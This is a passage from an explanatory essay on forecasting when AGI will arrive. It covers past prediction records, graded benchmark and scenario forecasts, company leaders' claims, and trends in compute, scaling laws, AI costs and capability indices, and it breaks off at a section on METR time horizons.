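- Experts did no better than anyone else, since 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell in the same range and the two graphs looked almost identical.
- Current predictions looked like the 15 that had already failed, so they probably contained the same mistakes.

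They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive late in their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory failed.

The conclusion that people remembered, the one about experts, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. An expert who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and noted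 that it was possible only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small and don't show which group is right, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner.

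The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw. Suppose in 1990 one person predicted AI in 10 years and another in 30. By 2012 the first prediction had failed, but the second could not fail until 2020. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short ones, and they should look different from the full set even if forecasting habits never change. So the resemblance between the two groups is not evidence that modern forecasts share the old mistakes. AI Impacts more fairly compared all predictions from before 2000 with all those from after it, and found that both groups predicted similar waits for AI.

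Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away, even though we might expect the date to get closer as time passes. Someone who gives AI a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new, will always put the median arrival date about twenty years ahead. A better reason to criticize forecasters is that several decades of research should have taught them something.

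The corrected study still shows wide disagreement and a tendency to predict dates about twenty years away. It does not support the claim that experts know no more than the public, although Sarma and colleagues repeated that claim as late as 2026.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Records from the past few years mostly show forecasters underestimating how fast AI would progress, but this is a recent change. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress.

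In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

The comparison includes two benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems. The comparison also includes the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

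| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, more optimistic than most of the panel | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above the average of experts, superforecasters and the public | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
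| Task length at 80% success | Todd | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On course in October 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors were far larger for the benchmarks than for revenue. The companies passed the superforecasters' revenue figure about five months early. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI came close to that more than three years sooner. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

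Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's own estimates fell between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. Second, forecasters misread how scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two points each time will forecast much too low.

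Some groups avoided these mistakes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly in December 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those predictions with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their worst forecast was for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than predicted.

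These respondents expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% a year earlier than Todd expected 32%, although they answered more than six months before he did. They chose to fill in a detailed survey about AI benchmarks, so they probably followed the subject more closely than LEAP's economists or superforecasters. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's reported score of 24% was twelve times the previous best, which gave anyone who answered late a much better starting point. Todd's "almost everyone" goes too far, because people who watched these tests closely could forecast them well a year ahead.

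### The missed forecasts in mathematics

The largest recorded miss concerns famous open problems. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.) VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports a forecast of 27 years from the previous survey, which implies 2050, so the expected date had moved later despite another year of progress.

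AI did it in less than two years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found the proof by working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

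Other forecasters had been closer, but few were close:

- On Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035. They gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.
- LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues report.
- Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.
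- Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Ranking these forecasts by Brier score is misleading. LEAP's 60% gets a respectable 0.16 and Todd's 7% gets a very poor 0.86, but the LEAP question allowed fifteen years and Todd's allowed about two. Someone who expected a solution in 2039 would have scored well on the first question and badly on the second. A fair comparison requires everyone's probability for the same date.

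The Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof may not count, although it would easily satisfy LEAP's wording.

Todd had assumed that original ideas would come well after success on difficult problems with known answers, but in mathematics the two arrived almost together. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had made a similar distinction between "grind", meaning progress that follows from effort and money, and "insight", meaning progress that needs a new idea. They argued that grind is fairly predictable and insight is not, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. They were right that people could not predict it. But most forecasters had treated the difficulty of the problem as a reason for a distant date, even though unpredictable progress can also come early.

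### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took an unusual risk by describing the future of AI almost month by month, with numbers. In their story, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, a difference many readers missed.

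Two of the forecasters graded the first part themselves in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, express each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality keeps up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moves half as fast. To work one out, take the time the scenario allowed for a change and divide it by the time the change really took:

pace = time in the scenario ÷ time in reality

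For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the valuation reached $500 billion in June, two months later. The actual valuation reached that level in October, after six months, so the pace was 2 ÷ 6, or about a third, of the scenario's.

OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025, but the best real result was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The first figure takes its prediction from a central run of the model behind the scenario, and the second from the curve on the original graph, which contained an error.

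Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%, averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. Averaging all predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but these methods give more weight to categories with many predictions. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

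A pace can be turned into a rough date. The scenario's final year runs from 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At a pace of 65%, that year would instead run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 80%, it would run from mid-2027 to September 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the pace has already changed. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario, provided that METR's estimate of the speed-up is right.

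One weakness of the grades is that the people who wrote the predictions also marked them, although they published a spreadsheet so that others can check. More importantly, the predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, so good results for that year are weak evidence for the sudden acceleration in 2027, which is the distinctive part of the scenario. The results do show that *AI 2027* was closer on some measures than forecasts that most people considered sober. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd notes that Anthropic was by then earning around $65 billion.

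### Predictions by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions, often in interviews. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a record of prominent ones, and by September it had settled five of eleven. One came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks four as missed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
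- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who was then working partly at Google, expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary by 2021.

The one-in-five success rate partly reflects the site's choice of the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are often the least careful. Marking a prediction "missed" also doesn't show how far off it was. Hospitals still employ radiologists years after Hinton's deadline, but Altman's prediction was much closer. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents for general tasks struggled to attract users in 2025, but Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September.

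Todd suggests a rule of thumb from the recent record. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months, or one to three times as long as they said. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Demis Hassabis's two to three years until AGI would become two to nine years. Nobody knows whether it does hold, because none of the leaders' long forecasts has come due. Anthropic's will come due soon. Sarma and colleagues quote its March 2025 statement that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

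### Why many experts will not name a date

Nobody has a track record in forecasting AGI. It has not arrived under any definition that most people accept, so no forecast of it has been right or wrong in a way that others can count. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts perform best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. AGI arrives once, and people who forecast it may wait decades to learn whether they were right. An expert who understands this has good reason to distrust their intuition about the date.

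Skill at building AI may not help much with forecasting it either. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compares asking AI developers about transformative AI with asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. The developers know part of the picture, but forecasting is different from building. Professional forecasters are practiced at forecasting but know less about AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups of participants. Members of the public did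 much worse. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, an AI researcher who has seen these results might reasonably prefer citing a trend to offering a personal date.

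AGI forecasting also has no established profession to set standards. Karnofsky lists the relevant fields, including AI, neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and finds no job or qualification that covers them all. The work is more like predicting an election than like academic political science. Hundreds of colleagues have criticised the methods behind a climate scientist's projection, but an AI researcher who gives a date for AGI mostly lacks that scrutiny and is speaking outside the field where they earned their reputation.

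Naming a date puts that reputation at risk. Forecasters whose date is too early risk joining Simon and Minsky in the standard list of failed predictions, while those whose date is too late look out of touch, as many researchers now do on mathematics, and may have encouraged others not to prepare. A vague answer, such as "within a few decades", is much safer because nobody can score it. These incentives probably keep some well-informed people silent, which leaves more room for those who enjoy attention or have something to sell.

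None of these reasons rules out giving probabilities. Karnofsky accepts that there is no expert consensus, but in 2021 he still estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He argues that decisions about AI cannot wait for a mature field of AI forecasting, just as governments could not have waited for a mature field of climate science if greenhouse gases had started to rise only recently. An expert may be right not to name a single year, but people who have to plan need at least a rough idea of whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is closer to 1% or 50%.

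### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Forecasters have no track record on AGI, so their forecasts of benchmark results, which can be checked within a year or two, are the obvious substitute. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on them too much. A forecaster may do well on exact, short-term questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a test, and badly on a distant, vague one, such as when AGI will arrive.

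It helps to divide an AGI forecast into two estimates, how fast measured abilities will improve and how much will remain to be done once AI systems solve the tests. Benchmark records are direct evidence about the first. People who expected FrontierMath scores to stay below a third until 2027 underestimated the speed of improvement, and if they used the same speed to date AGI, they should move that date earlier.

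We can learn much less about the second part from the records. If one forecaster puts AGI in 2030 and another puts it in 2060, ten years of their disagreement might come from the speed of progress, and twenty from whether AI will also need a new way to learn on the job. If the first forecaster then beat the second on every benchmark question, that would settle the ten-year disagreement about speed but almost none of the twenty-year disagreement about learning.

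Since 2025, success on mathematics benchmarks has carried over to original research, much sooner than most people expected. Forecasters who predicted high scores but dismissed them as exam technique would have been wrong about the research that followed. Todd points out, however, that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though AI's abilities grew much faster than they predicted. A computer can check a proof, which gives AI an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in most jobs.

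So there is reason to listen to forecasters with a good benchmark record about the speed of progress, and to discount a late date that depends on slow progress if the forecaster's record is poor. Predictions about milestones closer to AGI would be a better test, and a few can soon be checked, including Shane Legg's for "minimal AGI" and Lifland and colleagues' for a superhuman AI researcher.

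## Extending the trends in speed, cost and quality

AI models keep getting better, cheaper and faster, and many forecasters expect these gains to carry on until AI matches people. Their argument needs no theory of intelligence, which is part of its appeal, but it does depend on four claims:

- AI's quality, price and speed have improved at fairly steady rates for years.
- These gains come from growing compute and better methods, and companies will keep increasing both.
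- AI is not close to a ceiling.
- Enough further improvement of the same kind will produce AGI.

Measurements provide good evidence for the claim about past gains. They provide much less evidence about the limits of future gains, and they cannot show on their own how much improvement AGI requires.

### Measuring quality

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress because models soon reach the top of its scale. Sarma and colleagues observe that this often happens within two years of a benchmark's release. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

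Epoch AI uses a statistical method similar to one used in many school exams. A model gets a high score if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The method estimates scores and difficulty together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

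In the standard version of this method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1, and let ability rise by one unit a year, starting three units below the difficulty. The yearly scores are then 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see a slow start, a surge and a stall, although ability improved at the same speed throughout. The index tries to recover that steady improvement.

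The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) then scores about 126 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) about 154. The older scores are much less certain, and GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The figures differ partly because the earlier analysis splits the record by date and the newer one by type of model, but both show the rate of progress roughly doubling.

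To check whether the change was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, with a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster afterwards.

Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, an unusual programming test called WeirdML. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for those conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in pace.

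The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies use such checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it make many attempts and strengthening whatever led to success. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute, data and number of adjustable values that went into it. For an index that climbs in equal steps, a simple version is

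S = a + b × log(C)

where S is the score, C is compute, and a and b are constants. Each constant step in S needs C to grow by a constant multiple. If a fivefold increase in compute adds ten points, the next ten points need another fivefold increase, or 25 times the original compute. The ten after that need 125 times.

The best-known scaling laws describe how a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls as training compute, C, increases. The part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−α), where α is a small number. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts this part of the error by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

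So the same steady gain takes more compute every year, and slower growth in compute would slow progress without ending it. Suppose growth in compute accounted for all 14 points a year on the index. If that growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the index would still rise by about 8 points a year, because log(2.5) is 57% of log(5).

Sarma and colleagues describe scaling laws as an empirical regularity, meaning researchers have observed the pattern repeatedly but no theory guarantees it will continue. The laws also predict average error better than they predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

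Different kinds of training may follow different laws. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises essays in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models much less for each increase in compute than pre-training does, the stage when a model learns to predict text. If Ord is right, the fast progress since 2024 could be harder to sustain than the slower progress before it.

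### Growth in compute

Epoch AI publishes most of the current rates. The table also includes the price and speed measures discussed below.

| Quantity | Latest rate | What Epoch AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times a year since 2020 | Compute used to train the leading language models |
| New computing capacity | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
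| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | Performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips, after inflation |
| Training cost | 3.5 times a year | Cost of training the leading models |
| Price of fixed performance | Falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year | Price of reaching a chosen level of performance |
| Capacity for work by AI agents | 4.6 times in the latest year | Chip sales combined with tests of how much work the chips do |
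| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Combined score on about 40 benchmarks |

Training compute has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that it grows between four and six times a year. Companies spend 3.5 times as much on training each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, which together give 5.2 times as much compute, within that range.

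Chip performance per dollar does not improve smoothly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extrapolated from only one of those periods would have got the long-term rate badly wrong.

The world's supply of new AI computing capacity grows more slowly than training compute, and its growth has already slowed once. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next chips appear in the sales figures.

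Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the biggest training runs take a growing share of that supply. Suppose the largest run uses 2% of the world's AI capacity, training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold. The share would double every year and reach 64% after five years, so the two rates could not both last much longer. Epoch AI similarly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's compute supply, but that once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the supply does.

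### Better algorithms, lower prices and faster answers

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, has 540 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and scores about 115 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3-8B scored about 117 with 8 billion. The margins of error overlap, so the two models are best treated as tied, but the newer one is 67 times smaller. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. The saving in training was smaller, because developers get good results from small models partly by training them on much more text.

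Prices reflect both these improvements and cheaper hardware. The price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the kind of task. Even at the slowest of these rates, a job that costs $100 today would cost about 14 cents in three years.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. If prices fall ninefold and chips give 1.49 times more performance per dollar, about a sixfold drop remains to be explained. Better algorithms probably account for much of it, but more efficient software and lower profit margins also reduce prices. The sixfold figure is therefore an upper limit on what algorithms contributed in that case.

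Speed is harder to measure, because an operator can run the same model quickly for a few users or more slowly for many. The closest measure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is how much work AI agents could do worldwide, which grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Operators can use that gain to give faster answers, serve more people or let the model think for longer.

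### Evidence that complicates the story about cost

Old computer chips normally lose value quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says the cost of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. But in 2026, the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year GPU rental contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The hourly rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation had grown faster than the supply of chips. Memory had also become so expensive that some firms delayed or cancelled new servers.

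By November, rents for older chips had risen nearly 60% in a year, 星島日報 reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), even though Nvidia's share price had fallen by almost half since October. The newspaper mentioned tighter credit as another possible cause of the rise in rents. The shortage may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips and lower rents.

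Higher chip rents slow the fall in the price of AI but don't necessarily reverse it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a task to a sixth and rents rise by 60%, the task still costs 73% less. Rents are high partly because customers find AI useful enough to pay more for an old chip. High rents are a problem mainly for forecasts that assume the price of compute itself will always fall.

A separate worry is that the best results may cost more even as older results get cheaper. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked at what AI costs per hour of human work replaced. If an AI system costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, the cost is $10 an hour.

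Ord took the figures from a METR chart showing what several models cost to run and how long a task they could complete half the time. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. The more capable models also tended to cost more per hour, so part of their progress may have come from extra spending.

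Ord called this moderate evidence and warned that the chart covered few models and used estimated prices for OpenAI's. Wiblin had argued in January that AI was becoming uneconomical, but he partly withdrew the claim after an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that when AI completed a task successfully, it cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share had not risen as models took on longer work.

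The two studies measure cost differently. Ord used the spending limit that a model needs to reach its best result, and that limit has to cover the most expensive tasks. Redwood Research used the amount spent on tasks that models completed. This is closer to what a customer pays for a success, but it may understate the cost of models that mostly succeed on cheaper tasks.

Part of the disagreement also arises because "more compute per task" can mean two things. Redwood Research's post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Only the first makes AI less competitive with human labour. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on spending more on the same task, with some exceptions, such as winning gold at the International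 Mathematical Olympiad.

High costs may not last. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive to use at first but says that the price of any given ability then falls quickly. This matters for definitions of AGI that include a cost limit, such as LEAP's, which is set at five times the cost of human labour. If the first system with the required skills cost a hundred times as much as human labour, and prices fell ninefold a year, it would reach LEAP's limit in about 16 months. Cost could therefore delay AGI by a year or two under that definition, but is unlikely to delay it by decades unless prices stop falling.

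### Why an exponential looks like an S-curve

A logistic curve, or S-curve, begins in almost the same way as an exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling. If both start at 1 and initially double every year, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has the formula

y(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

where t is the number of years. The table compares it with an exponential and with a logistic curve whose ceiling is ten times higher.

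| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After five years, the exponential is only 3% above the lower logistic curve, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After seven years it is 13% higher, and after ten it is twice as high. Someone who studied the first five years would correctly report no sign of slowing in any of the three cases, but the forecasts for year 12 would range from 804 to 4,096.

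In the same example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 3.3 years before growth reaches half the ceiling, which happens in about year 13 instead of about year 10.

Compute is the trend most likely to follow an S-curve, because it grows exponentially and depends on physical resources. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line. Scaling laws imply that the index would flatten if compute levelled off and methods stopped improving. If only the growth of compute slowed, the index would keep rising in a straight line, but less steeply.

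A steady trend is therefore some evidence that no ceiling lies just ahead, because a curve close to its ceiling would already have started to bend. It gives almost no information about a ceiling five or ten doublings away. The shape of the early curve also does not show that a ceiling is near.

### Why it helps to know the cause of a trend

Wiblin gives an example of how extending a curve without asking what drives it can mislead. In the months up to May 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would have equalled the whole world's economic output in early 2028. The measurement was right, but customers' budgets limit how far revenue can grow.

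Even careful statistics cannot always show which curve to extend. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to measures of AI progress, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. On the three measures that sped up, several accelerating curves predicted recent data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth. These curves would give very different dates for AGI.

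When forecasters know what causes a trend, they can check each cause separately and may foresee a slowdown before it shows up in the data. Training compute grows because companies use more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company could instead start later with better chips and methods. Leading models should reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stops growing and nothing replaces it, a fivefold annual increase in compute would become about 3.6-fold.

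Companies could also realistically respond by using more chips, since the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Knowing the causes of a trend lets people break the vague question of whether it will continue into smaller ones about chips, power and money that they can investigate, although the forecast will still be uncertain.

It can also stop forecasters from overreacting to a sudden jump. When Anthropic introduced its model Mythos in 2026, the company's own version of the capabilities index rose in three months by about as much as it would normally rise in six. Wiblin suggests that Mythos was a much larger model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessor, and that Anthropic had trained it earlier than expected from past trends. A forecaster looking only at the curve might have concluded that progress had doubled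 in speed. Progress returned to its previous rate over the next two months, which fits Wiblin's explanation, although two months is too short a period to confirm it.

Scaling laws provide this kind of causal support for the argument from steady gains. Companies are deliberately increasing inputs that have improved models many times before, which is much better evidence than extrapolating from past scores. The support is weaker for gains from better algorithms, because nobody can list next year's discoveries, and weaker still for any ability that companies do not yet know how to train.

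### What predictions of a "wall" got wrong

Critics have repeatedly predicted that AI progress was about to stall. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work properly. Other commentators argued that AI could not do serious jobs without a major new capability, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training).

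Two months later, Karpathy had reversed this view. Programmers were letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 work on large projects on its own for hours. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Companies had used more compute, data and reinforcement learning, and models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step.

Small improvements of that kind can have large effects. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of projects. At 99.9%, it will finish about 90%. Agents that fail at most long projects may therefore need only to make fewer errors, though critics could easily conclude that the models lack some basic ability.

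People also judged progress by their reactions to single products. Much of the public saw GPT-5 as a disappointment in 2025, but its abilities were in line with the existing trend. Slow gains on an old benchmark can also make progress look slower than it is, because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

Another mistake was to assume that progress depended on a single method. Todd argued in early 2025 that there were four: pre-training, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building better software around them so they can act as agents. All four have kept working so far. When gains from one method shrink, companies can put more effort into another, and several S-curves in succession can look like one unbroken trend. For example, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies began to rely on newer methods.

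This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will stall within months, especially claims based on something today's models do badly. But it is not evidence that progress has no limits. Wiblin, who stresses how often these predictions failed, still expects progress to slow after about 2030 if AI has not begun to automate its own research, because the industry will by then be using a large share of the world's chips. Unlike most earlier predictions, this one is based on a physical limit and includes an approximate date.

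### Which score would be AGI?

Even a perfect forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index would not give a date for AGI, because nobody has established which score would count as AGI. The table starts from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 points in November 2025 and shows when the index would reach three possible thresholds, both at the current rate and at the slower rate of models without reasoning.

| Hypothetical AGI score | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
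|---|---|---|
| 170 | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 200 | Early 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| 250 | Late 2032 | Late 2041 |

The score chosen as the threshold for AGI affects the forecast about as much as the speed of progress does. At the current rate, raising the threshold from 170 to 250 moves the forecast date back by almost six years, and the index gives forecasters no basis for choosing between the two. Its two fixed points are the scores of particular models, not of people. A score of 200 means only that a model is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model with a score of 100.

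Testing people on the same benchmarks could show which score matches a typical adult or a leading expert on those questions. However, an index can include only abilities that somebody has turned into a test. If AI keeps improving at mathematics and programming but remains poor at running a business, it could outscore every human expert and still not meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every desk job.

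The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it has a defined endpoint, a score of 100%. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, or about 12.5 points a year, and a straight line through those scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But that date is based on only two models and assumes that every ability, including long-term memory, will keep pace with the average.

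## Turning a trend in task length into a date

METR measures progress in hours of human work, which avoids the arbitrary units of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, we can calculate when they will reach a month or a year of work.

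Forecasters use this extrapolation more than any other. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR measures a time horizon

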